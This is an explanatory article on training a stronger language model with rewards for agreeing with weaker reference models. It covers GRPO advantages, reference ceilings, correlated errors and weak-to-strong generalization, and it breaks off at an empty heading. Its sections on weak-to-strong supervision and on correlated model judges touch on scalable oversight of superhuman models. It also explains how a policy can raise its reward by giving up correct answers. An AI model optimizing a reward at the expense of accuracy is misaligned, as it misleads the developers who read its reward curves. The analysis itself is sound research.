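# Rewarding a stronger language model for agreeing with weaker ones

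## How a model is rewarded for matching weaker models

Reinforcement learning is a standard way to improve a language model after pretraining on text. The model answers a question several times, a program scores the answers, and an optimizer changes the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. For math questions, the program usually compares the final answer with a known correct one, called the gold label. For programming questions, it runs the code against tests. The score is typically 1 or 0 in both cases.

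When a question has no gold label and no test, a developer can put it to other language models, called references, and reward the model in training, called the policy, for giving the same answer. This agreement reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The method works on any question whose answers a program can compare, even if nobody knows the right one.

When the references are weaker than the policy, they will be wrong on some questions that the policy gets right, and the policy receives no reward for those correct answers.

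### Why use weaker references at all

Developers can use a stronger model to supervise a weaker one, but the strongest model has no such supervisor, and other sources of supervision tend to become scarce at about the same point. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, argue that labeling by hand becomes impractical as tasks grow in number and difficulty. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, add that many tasks people want models to do, such as answering open-ended questions, have no automatic checkers, and that human evaluators may need a model's help to find errors in work at or above expert level. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that new and specialized fields can lack both labeled data and reliable checkers. The shortage affects testing as well as training.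 Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, observe that strong supervision on hard tasks is often missing when it is needed to evaluate frontier models.

Human labels also contain errors. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) estimates that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, a set of mathematical reasoning steps carefully labeled by trained annotators, are wrong. In practice, the comparison is often between two noisy signals, and human labels cost far more than a weaker model's.

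Weaker models are plentiful, cheap to query and right on a fair share of questions. The hope is that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels will become more accurate than the weaker model, which is called weak-to-strong generalization. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) present it as a response to models approaching and sometimes passing human performance.

A weak model might be able to teach a strong one partly because a strong model often gets the right answer in some of its samples but not reliably. In the *DeepSeekMath* experiments, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of the model's most common answer but not the chance that at least one of its samples was right. The training seems to have made existing right answers more frequent without adding new ones. If reinforcement learning mostly does this, the reward only has to favor the right answer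 often enough, and a weaker model may be able to provide such a reward.

### One training step

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete version of the procedure, in which models reward one another. The procedure is easiest to follow for one policy and one question.

The policy answers the question K times. Sampling is random, so the K responses differ in their reasoning and often in their conclusions. Yang, Bian and colleagues set K to 12 for text models and 8 for models that also read images. A parser then extracts the final answer from each response, such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. The reasoning itself is not scored.

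The references answer the same question, and their most common answer, the consensus, becomes the target. Yang, Bian and colleagues sample a single reference K times and take its majority answer. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, has several separately trained models answer once each, without seeing one another's work, and takes the most common answer. Both methods need a rule for when two answers count as the same. Liu uses symbolic equality in mathematics and the chosen letter in multiple choice. For code, Liu runs the programs on the same inputs and groups those with identical outputs, because two correct programs rarely have the same text.

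Each of the K samples then gets 1 if it matches the target and 0 if it doesn't, whether or not the target is correct.

The optimizer doesn't use these rewards raw. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced, first turns each one into an advantage, which measures how well a sample did compared with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

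If k of the K samples match, rewards of 0 and 1 have a mean of k/K and a standard deviation of √(k(K − k))/K. With K = 8 and six matches, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each matching sample gets an advantage of +0.58 and each of the other two gets −1.73. With four matches, the advantages are +1 and −1. With one match, that sample gets +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so the rarer outcome has the larger weight per sample.

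A question produces an update only when some of the policy's eight samples match the references' consensus answer and others don't. If all or none match, every reward equals the mean. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call such groups silent. They studied rewards from a checker that marks answers right or wrong, and on 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates, they put the share of silent groups at 44% for groups of eight. The same formula holds for agreement rewards, with "matches the consensus" in place of "correct".

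The optimizer then raises the log-probability of every token in a sample with a positive advantage and lowers it in a sample with a negative one. All tokens in a response share one advantage, even those in reasoning steps that didn't affect the result. GRPO limits how far the policy moves in two ways: it caps how much the objective can gain from changing a token's probability in one update, and it subtracts a penalty for drifting from a fixed copy of the model. Bay and Yearick prove that, without these limits, the update for one question points from the average non-matching sample toward the average matching one, scaled by the group's standard deviation, which peaks at 0.5 when half the samples match.

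Liu used an alternative to GRPO called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which keeps up to two matching responses out of eight and trains the policy to imitate them. Responses that don't match are left out of the training data, so the method never directly lowers their probability.

### Self-voting is a different method

The policy can also supply its own target through self-voting. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), Zuo and colleagues sample 64 answers from the policy, take the majority answer as the target, and train on 32 of the samples with a reward for matching it. They used this method to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model with seven billion parameters, on the unlabeled questions of the AIME 2024 competition. Its accuracy on those same questions rose from 12.9% to 40.2%.

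Success with either self-voting or separate references does not show that the other works, even though both use a majority vote, a 0/1 reward and usually GRPO. In self-voting, the target changes with the policy, so targets get better as the policy improves but reinforce an error if the policy drifts toward it. Yang, Bian and colleagues found that TTRL's accuracy collapsed late in training, while two models from different developers that rewarded each other stayed stable and finished about 22 percentage points higher on MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

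Separate models also make less similar mistakes than repeated samples of one model. Liu found that the average correlation between panel members' errors was 0.68 for repeated samples of one model, 0.52 for models of different sizes from one family, and 0.47 for models from different families. Even across families, the errors were far from independent.

Liu also compared the targets directly by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 6,000 grade-school mathematics problems. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 1.5 points with the policy's own majority as the target, by 4.5 with the consensus of three other models, and by 5.5 with gold labels. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the gains were 9.0 points for self-voting, 8.5 for the consensus, and 10.5 for gold labels, so the consensus no longer had an advantage over self-voting. Liu ran each arm once, so the half-point difference between those two is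 not meaningful. The experiment is decent evidence that outside models can beat self-voting for a small policy, but it is little evidence about references weaker than the policy, because two of the three reference models were 7-billion-parameter mathematics models, several times the size of the smaller policy.

### Four cases for every question

The table has five rows, one for each possible result of comparing an answer from the policy with the references' consensus: both are right, only the policy is right, only the references are right, both give the same wrong answer, or they give different wrong answers.

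| Policy's answer | References' consensus | Agreement reward | Reward with a gold label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong, same answer | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong, different answer | 0 | 0 |

When a question has one right answer, the agreement reward differs from the gold-label reward in only two rows, and in both the consensus is wrong. The policy's K samples can fall in different rows, since some may be right and others wrong.

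A model can earn reward for a wrong answer if the other models give the same one. Liu had four models from different families answer 530 competition mathematics problems and found none on which all four agreed on a wrong answer. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, there were six such cases among 198. In two of them, the models' answer was correct but in a format the grader didn't recognize. The other four came from common conventions, such as giving an enthalpy of formation per mole when the gold label gave it per gram. Shared errors are much more common when a question has few possible wrong answers. On MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test, all four models agreed on a wrong answer for about 14% of questions.

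Wrong answers do less damage when they differ from one another. Mehrish and Vascon (2026) observe in *CoRE*, their study of self-voting, that many wrong samples then fail to match even a wrong target, so they get a reward of 0, just as they would with a gold label.

In the remaining case, only the policy is right. Its answer is then a correct minority answer, meaning a right answer that differs from the references' consensus. For example, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. The question spread on social media in February 2026, and Wunderlich put it to 53 models for the company Opper in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Forty-two answered "walk", mostly on the grounds that 50 meters is a short distance. Over ten repeats, five models were right every time and 33 were never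 right.

Suppose the references are three of those 33 models, and their consensus is "walk". The policy gives the correct answer, "drive", in seven of eight samples. Those seven samples each get a reward of 0 and an advantage of −0.38, while the wrong one gets an advantage of +2.65, so the optimizer makes "walk" more likely.

Newer models still fall into this kind of trap. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions on the same pattern, in which a prominent number distracts from an unmet precondition. The best of the 12 models they tested, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap 54.8% of the time, and eight of the 12 did so less than 30% of the time. Wu and colleagues selected questions that made models fail, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday use, but they do show that many models can get the same easy questions wrong.

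A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and the agreement reward will treat it the same as sound reasoning. In Wunderlich's first round, two of the models that answered "drive" argued that producing the food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than driving would. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler case. Six of the seven open-weight models in its case study preferred "walk". The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred "drive", but it had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 meters away. Its car wash answer came more from a general lean toward driving than from understanding that the car had to be at the car wash.

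### What the reward pays for and what training produces

Anyone deciding whether to use an agreement reward has two questions to answer, and the answers can differ.

The policy is rewarded for matching the consensus of the weaker reference models, whether or not that consensus is correct. A policy that always gave the consensus answer would get the maximum reward, and its accuracy would equal that of the consensus, the reference ceiling. A policy that is better than its references starts above this ceiling, so training it to maximum reward would make it worse.

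In practice, training doesn't reach the reward's maximum, because it takes a limited number of small steps, silent groups contribute nothing, and an update from one question changes the policy's behavior on others. Yang, Bian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with rewards from the smaller Qwen2.5-3B. Before training, the 3B model averaged 42.1% across seven benchmarks and the 7B model 50.4%. Afterward the 7B model reached 55.8%, against 57.9% for the same model trained with gold labels. Copying the 3B model would have maximized the reward, yet training widened the 7B model's lead in accuracy. The seven benchmarks include coding and science, though, so the averages don't show how often the trained policy copied the 3B model's mistakes on its training problems.

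Researchers don't yet agree on when to expect a result like that. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is unsettled when label-free training works, and cites runs that collapsed, reinforced the model's existing preferences, or lost correct answers where the consensus was wrong. Average accuracy can rise despite that last kind of loss, because a policy can become more consistent on thousands of questions that its references get right while learning the wrong answer to one they get wrong, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash.

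## Calculating the ceiling set by the references

How much a policy can gain or lose from an agreement reward depends mostly on where its references are wrong. A developer with a few hundred gold labels can work this out before training starts.

### Why copying the references earns the most

Let q(a|x) be the probability that the references' consensus on question x is the answer a. A policy that answers a gets a reward of 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise, so the expected reward for a is q(a|x). If the policy gives each answer a with probability π(a|x), its expected reward on the question is

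Σₐ π(a|x) q(a|x)

This sum is a weighted average of the q values, so it can't exceed the largest one. The policy gets the most reward by always giving the most likely consensus answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

If the references have answered each question once and their consensus is fixed, q is 1 for the consensus answer and 0 for every other answer. The policy with the highest reward then copies the consensus on every question, so it is exactly at the reference ceiling.

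If a developer samples the references again at every training step, the ceiling is the accuracy of their most likely consensus answer, which can be much higher than the accuracy of one sample. Suppose a single reference answers 100 questions with two possible answers each. It is right 55% of the time on 90 of them and always wrong on the other ten. One sample per question is right 49.5% of the time, but a policy that always gives the reference's more likely answer gets 90 questions right. If the developer instead samples the reference once and keeps those answers as fixed targets, the targets include its random mistakes and the ceiling drops to about 49.5%.

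Voting over repeated samples removes chance mistakes in the same way. According to *Label-free steering* (2026), with G samples and K possible answers, the majority is wrong with probability at most (K − 1)·exp(−GΔ²/2), where Δ is the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the most popular wrong one. For two answers with probabilities of 75% and 25%, the bound is 22% at 12 samples and 0.03% at 64. It holds only if the right answer is the most likely one. If a wrong answer is the most likely, more samples make a wrong target more likely.

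Researchers who design payments for crowdsourced reports call this reward output agreement. In an example from *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), a worker who observes x and thinks a peer has a 70% chance of reporting x expects 0.7 of the payment for reporting x and 0.3 for reporting y. According to *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025), honest reporting earns the highest expected payment under this rule if whatever a worker observes is also what the peer most likely observed. A policy stronger than its references fails that condition on the questions that matter most. On the car wash question, for example, it could reason its way to "drive" and still have good reason to expect "walk" from the references.

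### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose the policy and its references answer the same 1,000 questions, and the consensus is fixed.

| | References right | References wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Policy right | 550 | 250 |
| Policy wrong | 50 | 150 (60 with the same wrong answer) |

The policy is right on 800 of the 1,000 questions, and the reference consensus is right on 600. The policy matches the consensus on the 550 questions that both get right and on 60 where both give the same wrong answer, so its average reward is 0.61. A perfect policy would match only on the 600 questions the consensus gets right and would earn 0.60. A policy that copied the consensus would earn 1.00 with an accuracy of 60%.

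The perfect policy earns slightly less than the current one because it loses agreement on the 60 questions where the current policy shares the references' wrong answer and gains agreement on only the 50 that the references alone get right. Any policy will earn more than a perfect one if it shares more wrong answers with its references than there are questions that only the references get right.

The current policy can raise its reward by 0.39, from 0.61 to 1.00. The table shows where that increase could come from, along with two improvements in accuracy that the reward doesn't encourage.

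| Change in the policy's answers | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Learns the 50 right answers that only the references had | +5 points | +0.05 |
| Swaps its own wrong answer for the references' wrong answer on 90 questions | 0 | +0.09 |
| Gives up its 250 correct minority answers | −25 points | +0.25 |
| Corrects the 60 shared errors | +6 points | −0.06 |
| Corrects the other 90 errors | +9 points | 0 |

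About an eighth of the available reward comes from real improvement, and almost two thirds comes from abandoning correct answers. In the best case, the policy learns the 50 answers and changes nothing else, which raises its accuracy to 85% and its reward to 0.66. But a policy that learned nothing and gave up 50 correct minority answers would also earn 0.66, at 75% accuracy, so a developer can't tell from a rising reward curve which of these happened.

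The figure of 0.61 is also the accuracy the policy would appear to have if it were graded against the references' answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this distortion on HELM, a public leaderboard with answers from 71 models to multiple-choice questions. They used the most accurate model from each company as a judge, grading the other models against its answers. The judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong. They also overrated weaker models that shared their errors, especially models from the same company.

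### Four meanings of "beyond the references"

When a developer reports that a policy went beyond its references, they may mean that it beat the average reference, the best reference, the references' consensus, or the policy before training, and these are very different achievements.

Voting alone can beat the average reference. The classic result is the Condorcet jury theorem, which covers M voters choosing between two answers, each right with probability p > 0.5 and each erring independently of the others. The majority is then right with a probability that *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) writes out as

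Σ C(M,k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴹ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from M/2 (rounded up) to M

where C(M,k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of M. Three references at 60% give 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648. A policy could learn nothing except to copy their vote and still finish 4.8 points above each of them.

Real references don't err independently, and *Bridging Dependence* (2026) notes that correlated errors can reduce or reverse the advantage of a majority vote. In the study of local government, three classifiers of speakers at city council meetings all used the same underlying model and were 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% accurate. Their majority vote was 87.7% accurate, while three independent classifiers with those accuracies would have reached 94.3%.

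Beating the best reference is harder, particularly when one reference is much better than the rest. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) shows that a plain majority is the best way to combine equally accurate models, and that a sufficiently strong model should outweigh all the others combined. If there are two possible answers and the models' errors are independent, an 80% accurate model is right with odds of 4 to 1, and a 60% accurate one with odds of 1.5 to 1. When three 60% references all disagree with an 80% policy, their combined odds are 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, so the policy's answer is still slightly more likely to be right, but its agreement reward is 0.

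Agreement between references counts for more when a question has many possible answers, because independent mistakes would rarely land on the same one. With ten equally tempting options, two references that are each 60% accurate outweigh the 80% accurate policy when they agree. This assumes that wrong answers are spread across the options, which is often not true of multiple-choice questions.

In measurements, a majority vote seldom beats the group's best member by much. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) tested every group of three from 30 models on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test. The majority beat the group's best member in 9.98% of the 4,060 groups. This comparison is a little unfair to the vote, because Kim picked the best member with the same questions used to score the vote. Picking it on one half of the questions and scoring on the other raised the share to 18.7%.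 Every group had questions that the best member got wrong and another member got right, but voting mostly failed to make use of that knowledge.

In two studies of larger panels, voting also scored below the best single model. In *From Small to Large* (2026), twelve models voting on medical questions scored 88.0%, against 88.3% for the best of them, at about ten times the cost. The six smaller models together scored 85.1%, below the 86.8% of their own best member. The best four-model committee reached 89.4%, but finding it required the gold labels. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting on legal questions scored 84.3%, against 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong option.

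Comparing a policy with the consensus requires the consensus's accuracy, which usually differs from the score published for a single reference. For example, Yang, Bian and colleagues trained a 7B policy that ended 13.7 points above its 3B reference's average score. But the reward target was a majority vote over the reference's samples, which is usually more accurate than one sample, so the policy's lead over the consensus was probably smaller.

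Improvement over the starting point is the most useful result for a developer, and the easiest to misread if the policy started below its supervisor. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned strong models on the labels of smaller models across 15 language tasks. The strong models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%. But the smaller models had already been trained on each task and averaged 79.2%, so the strong models could gain about four points just by copying them. Copying can't explain the other 3.3 points. In the 1,000-question example, the policy starts 20 points above the consensus and would lose all 20 by copying it.

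### Predicting the consensus from three measurements

A developer can measure the consensus's accuracy directly on labeled questions. A formula helps to show what a different panel would do, and Liu derived one, which *LLMs as a Jury* calls a parameter-free law. It takes the number of models M and three measurements of the panel:

- a, the average accuracy of the members;
- ρ, the average correlation between two members' errors;
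- s, the shared-misconception rate, which is the probability that a model that gets a question wrong gives the wrong answer that other mistaken models also tend to give.

The law assumes that each question has a hidden difficulty, which sets the chance p that any one model answers it correctly. Difficulty varies across questions according to a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Its mean is a, and its spread makes any two models' errors correlate at ρ. A model that errs gives the shared wrong answer with probability s, and otherwise gives some wrong answer of its own. The probability that all M models give the same wrong answer, which Liu calls the shared-error floor, is then

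floor = sᴹ × ∏ ((1 − a)k + j) / (k + j), for j = 0 to M − 1, with k = 1/ρ − 1

The product is the probability that every model errs, and sᴹ is the probability that they all err in the same way.

For three members with an accuracy of 0.6, a correlation of 0.5 and a misconception rate of 0.5, k = 1 and (1 − a)k = 0.4, so the product is 0.4/1 × 1.4/2 × 2.4/3 = 0.224. Multiplying by 0.5³ gives a floor of 0.028, or 28 in every 1,000 questions. If the errors were independent, the product would be 0.4³ = 0.064 and the floor would be 0.008.

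The ceiling can be low even when the floor is low. In this case, the consensus's accuracy under the law is 73.4%, so it is wrong on 266 questions per 1,000, but it is unanimously wrong on only 28 of them. The floor matters most to a developer who trains only on unanimous questions, because it counts the errors that this filtering can't remove. With an ordinary majority reward, all 266 errors affect training.

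Even 73.4% is optimistic, because Liu's formula assumes that the right answer wins whenever it ties with wrong ones. A training program can't do that without gold labels, and if it breaks ties at random, the accuracy falls to 65.0%. With only two possible answers, where three voters can't tie, the accuracy is 60.8%. The same three references would reach 64.8% if their errors were independent, so a correlation of 0.5 removes most of the benefit of voting.

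Adding references doesn't remove this ceiling. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) uses a related model in which a hidden, normally distributed variable correlates the members' errors. As the panel grows, the error rate of its vote levels off above zero. If members are 60% accurate and have a correlation of 0.5 in that hidden variable, an infinite panel is 64.0% accurate, which is less accurate than a panel of three independent members.

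Liu tested the law on four models from different developers and seven sets of questions.

| Questions | Consensus accuracy, measured | Predicted | Floor, measured | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 97.3% | 97.5% | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 95.9% | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 73.4% | 75.9% | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 75.6% | 0.000 | 0.011 |
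| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 53.1% | 0.000 | 0.016 |
| GPQA | 36.9% | 38.1% | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 46.1% | 0.143 | 0.155 |

The predictions are good where the panel is strong and too optimistic on the AIME sets, which have only 30 problems each. AIME 2025 shows most clearly why the floor and the ceiling need separate columns, because the models never agreed unanimously on a wrong answer there, yet their consensus was wrong on more than half the problems. OlympiadBench had a higher floor than GPQA, although Liu describes the floor as near zero on competition mathematics and noticeable on science. The law predicted only about half of the OlympiadBench floor. The GPQA accuracies are also low for such strong models. Strict answer matching may be partly to blame, as it was for two of the panel's unanimous errors there.

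For MMLU-Pro, the original formula predicted a floor of 0.411, almost three times the measured one, because it assumed a single shared wrong answer per question, while MMLU-Pro questions have several tempting ones. Liu replaced s with a separate rate for each popular wrong answer, and the table uses that version.

The law is "parameter-free" only in that Liu didn't fit it to the results it predicts. All its inputs depend on knowing which answers are right, so a developer needs labeled questions from the same field. With 500 labeled questions, the 90% interval around the predicted accuracy extended about 1.4 points either way.

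The formula also shows how much a developer gains from more varied references. Liu measured correlations from 0.68 for repeated samples of one model down to 0.47 across families. In the three-member case with random tie-breaks, lowering the correlation from 0.68 to 0.47 raises consensus accuracy only from 63.1% to 65.3%. That gain is worth having if the extra models are available anyway, but it would do little for a policy that starts at 80%.

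Liu also used the consensus to choose among one model's answers, which is close to what an agreement reward does within one group of samples. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and the selector picked the one whose answer the panel supported most. On AIME 2024 this got 56.7% of problems right, the best score possible with those candidates. The model's own majority answer got 36.7%, and choosing by the model's scores of its own solutions got 30.0%. The 20-point lead over the majority is only six problems, but the panel's choices also beat the majority by 7.2 points on the 674 problems of OlympiadBench. On GPQA the lead was 2.6 points, which is within the noise, and a perfect selector would have reached 53.0%.

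The panel also matched or beat four trained reward models on the four question sets where Liu compared them. So a consensus of peers judges a model's samples well, at least in mathematics. But the panel members were about as strong as Qwen3-235B, and the result provides little evidence about references that are clearly weaker than the policy.

Liu admits that voting doesn't beat the strongest member when the members' strengths are very unequal. On HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, the members scored between 81.1% and 93.3%, and the consensus scored 90.9%. The argument for voting anyway is that a developer without labels rarely knows which member is best. That argument is weaker when the strongest model is the policy itself, because the developer usually has good reason to think it is the strongest.

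### Whether errors become more alike as models improve

Two studies from 2025 found that the correlation between references grows as models get better. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. On HELM the average was 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, it was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models had more errors in common even after the researchers controlled for company, architecture and size.

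Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions by chance, so Goel and colleagues used CAPA, a measure that corrects for accuracy. CAPA is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the maximum possible value of that difference. It uses the probabilities the models assign to each option and treats different wrong answers as disagreement. Among 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with accuracy.

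In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) dispute what such numbers mean. Nikhil Garg is also an author of the paper by Kim and colleagues. Jo and colleagues argue that some questions are harder than others, so two models that reason separately will both fail on the hard ones and look correlated. When they added a difficulty rating for each question to the baseline, most of the excess correlation on HELM disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative.

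The correction can also hide real similarity, because the difficulty ratings come from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues fitted the ratings to OpenAI's models alone, those models' errors appeared independent. When they added other companies' models, the correlation reappeared. On the Hugging Face data, models clustered by developer, and the researchers concluded that some of the shared error there is real.

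Two later studies tried to separate difficulty from similarity. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten benchmarks, using the models outside each pair to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Even allowing for this, pairs shared more wrong answers than chance would produce. The excess was smaller for pairs whose writing had less structure in common, as measured by how well a compression program could shrink their texts together. It averaged 0.167 for the most similar fifth of pairs and 0.086 for the least similar fifth, out of a maximum of 1. This gives developers a rough way to pick references without labels, though the relationship was clear on only some of the benchmarks.

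Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested models as judges that choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate, and their errors correlated at 0.56. The errors of five much less accurate open models correlated at 0.20. Adjusting for difficulty, as measured by the open models, barely changed the average correlation among six frontier judges, which was 0.465 before and 0.467 after. Measuring difficulty with models other than the judges being compared avoids most of the problem that Jo and colleagues identified. But open models that are right about two thirds of the time may be a poor guide to which questions are hard for a frontier model.

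The dispute matters little for the reference ceiling, because if three references all miss a question, their consensus is wrong whether they share a misconception or the question is hard. The cause does matter when a developer tries to raise the ceiling. More varied references can correct a shared misconception, while better references are more likely to help with hard questions.

Some of the correlations in this literature deserve less weight. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74–0.82 between the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. It defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model, so even excellent forecasters would have strongly correlated errors on events that nobody can foresee. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT and Claude models gave the same confident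 wrong answers on GPQA, but its comparison uses only 46 questions and isn't statistically significant.

A common way to summarize this dependence is the effective number of votes, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges. The three frontier judges in the study by Hossain and colleagues count as 1.4 independent judges, and a bank of ten open judges counts as about 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 2.18 effective votes for a panel of nine. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of items. If their errors were independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item in the whole set. The measure describes how much evidence agreement provides, but Hossain and colleagues warn that it doesn't predict the majority's accuracy. In their data, a mixed bank of eleven judges had 3.8 effective votes and was 91.5% accurate, while the three frontier judges had 1.4 and were 93.3%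 accurate.

More polling doesn't correct mistakes that a panel's members share. *Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent gain in accuracy from polling with up to 25 times the compute of a single answer, across five benchmarks where answers are hard to check.

These studies mostly compare models of similar strength. The correlation between a strong policy and its weak references has a different effect, and Hossain and colleagues found a low correlation of 0.07 between a frontier judge and an open one. In the 1,000-question example, the policy's errors and the references' errors have a correlation of 0.36. If it were 0.07 and both accuracies stayed the same, both would be wrong on about 94 questions. The references alone would then be right on 106 questions instead of 50, and the policy alone on 306 instead of 250. With both accuracies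 fixed, the policy always gets 200 more questions right than the references, so a less similar reference adds as many correct minority answers that the policy could lose as new answers it could learn.

Which effect is larger depends on training. Goel and colleagues found that strong models gained more from weak labels on tasks where the two models' errors were less alike. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 once they controlled for the difference in accuracy. Their weak models were on average more accurate than the strong ones at the start, so the strong models had more to gain than to lose from the labels. A policy that starts out much more accurate than its references has more to lose.

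## Predicting whether the strong model will copy the references' errors

Training usually stops well before a policy earns the maximum reward by copying its references. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when training happens to stop after the policy has learned from what the references get right but before it has learned their mistakes. How likely this is depends mostly on how easy the mistakes are to learn.

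Most of the evidence comes from experiments without a reward, in which a strong model (the student) trains directly on the labels of a weak model (the teacher). Reinforcement learning has an important difference, which is that a policy can only pick up a wrong answer it already sometimes gives. But the optimum is the same, since a student that fits its teacher's labels perfectly is exactly as accurate as the teacher.

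### The original experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, designed the experiment that most later work copies. They wanted to know whether people could supervise models smarter than themselves, and they used a small model in place of the people. First they fine-tuned the small model on gold labels and had it label new examples. Then they fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels. Finally, they fine-tuned a second copy of the larger model on gold labels, to find out how well it could have done. The three accuracies give the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

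PGR = (student − teacher) / (gold-trained strong model − teacher)

If the teacher is 60% accurate, the student 75% and the gold-trained model 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that is only as accurate as its teacher scores 0.

Burns and colleagues used models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language tasks, all converted to yes/no questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% when the teacher was nearly their size and almost nothing when it was tiny. Students did worst on reward modeling, which involves predicting which of two chatbot responses a person preferred, and recovered only about 10% of the gap.

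The students often agreed with their teachers at a rate higher than the teachers' accuracy, so they must have copied some mistakes. But larger students agreed with the teacher's errors less than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to fit them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have a hard time fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited fine-tuning data. With unlimited data, Burns and colleagues would expect the student to imitate its teacher perfectly, giving a PGR of zero.

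When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points over training to the end, but finding that peak requires gold labels. Choosing when to stop by agreement with the teacher's labels recovered only about a third of the benefit, so a developer who watches only the agreement reward will probably stop at the wrong time too.

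Burns and colleagues also tried changing the loss so that the student could hold on to its own confident answers:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(student, teacher's label) + α × CE(student, student's own answer)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual measure of how far a model's probabilities are from a target, and the student's own answer is its prediction rounded to yes or no. If the student gives "yes" a probability of 90% and the teacher's label is "no", ordinary training pulls the 90% toward 0%. The confidence loss with α = 0.5 pulls it only toward 50%. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. But it helps the student keep its confident answers even when they are wrong, and it did slightly worse than ordinary training for small students.

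### A good PGR can hide a loss

PGR compares the student with its teacher and does not account for how good the student was before training. This matters little when the student starts out unable to do the task, but a lot when a policy starts ahead of its references.

The policy in the 1,000-question example was 80% accurate when its references were 60% accurate. If training on gold labels would bring it to 90%, its PGR is 0.67 before any training. If an agreement reward then lowers its accuracy to 75%, its PGR is 0.5, which is about the figure Burns and colleagues reported for GPT-4, and the policy has lost five points.

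Some of the early success may also come from knowledge that was easy to bring out. Burns and colleagues found that, on many of seven language tasks, prompting the largest models with five correctly labeled examples worked about as well as fine-tuning them on gold labels. A developer should therefore compare a trained policy with both its references and the same policy before training, given a good prompt.

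### The best results since

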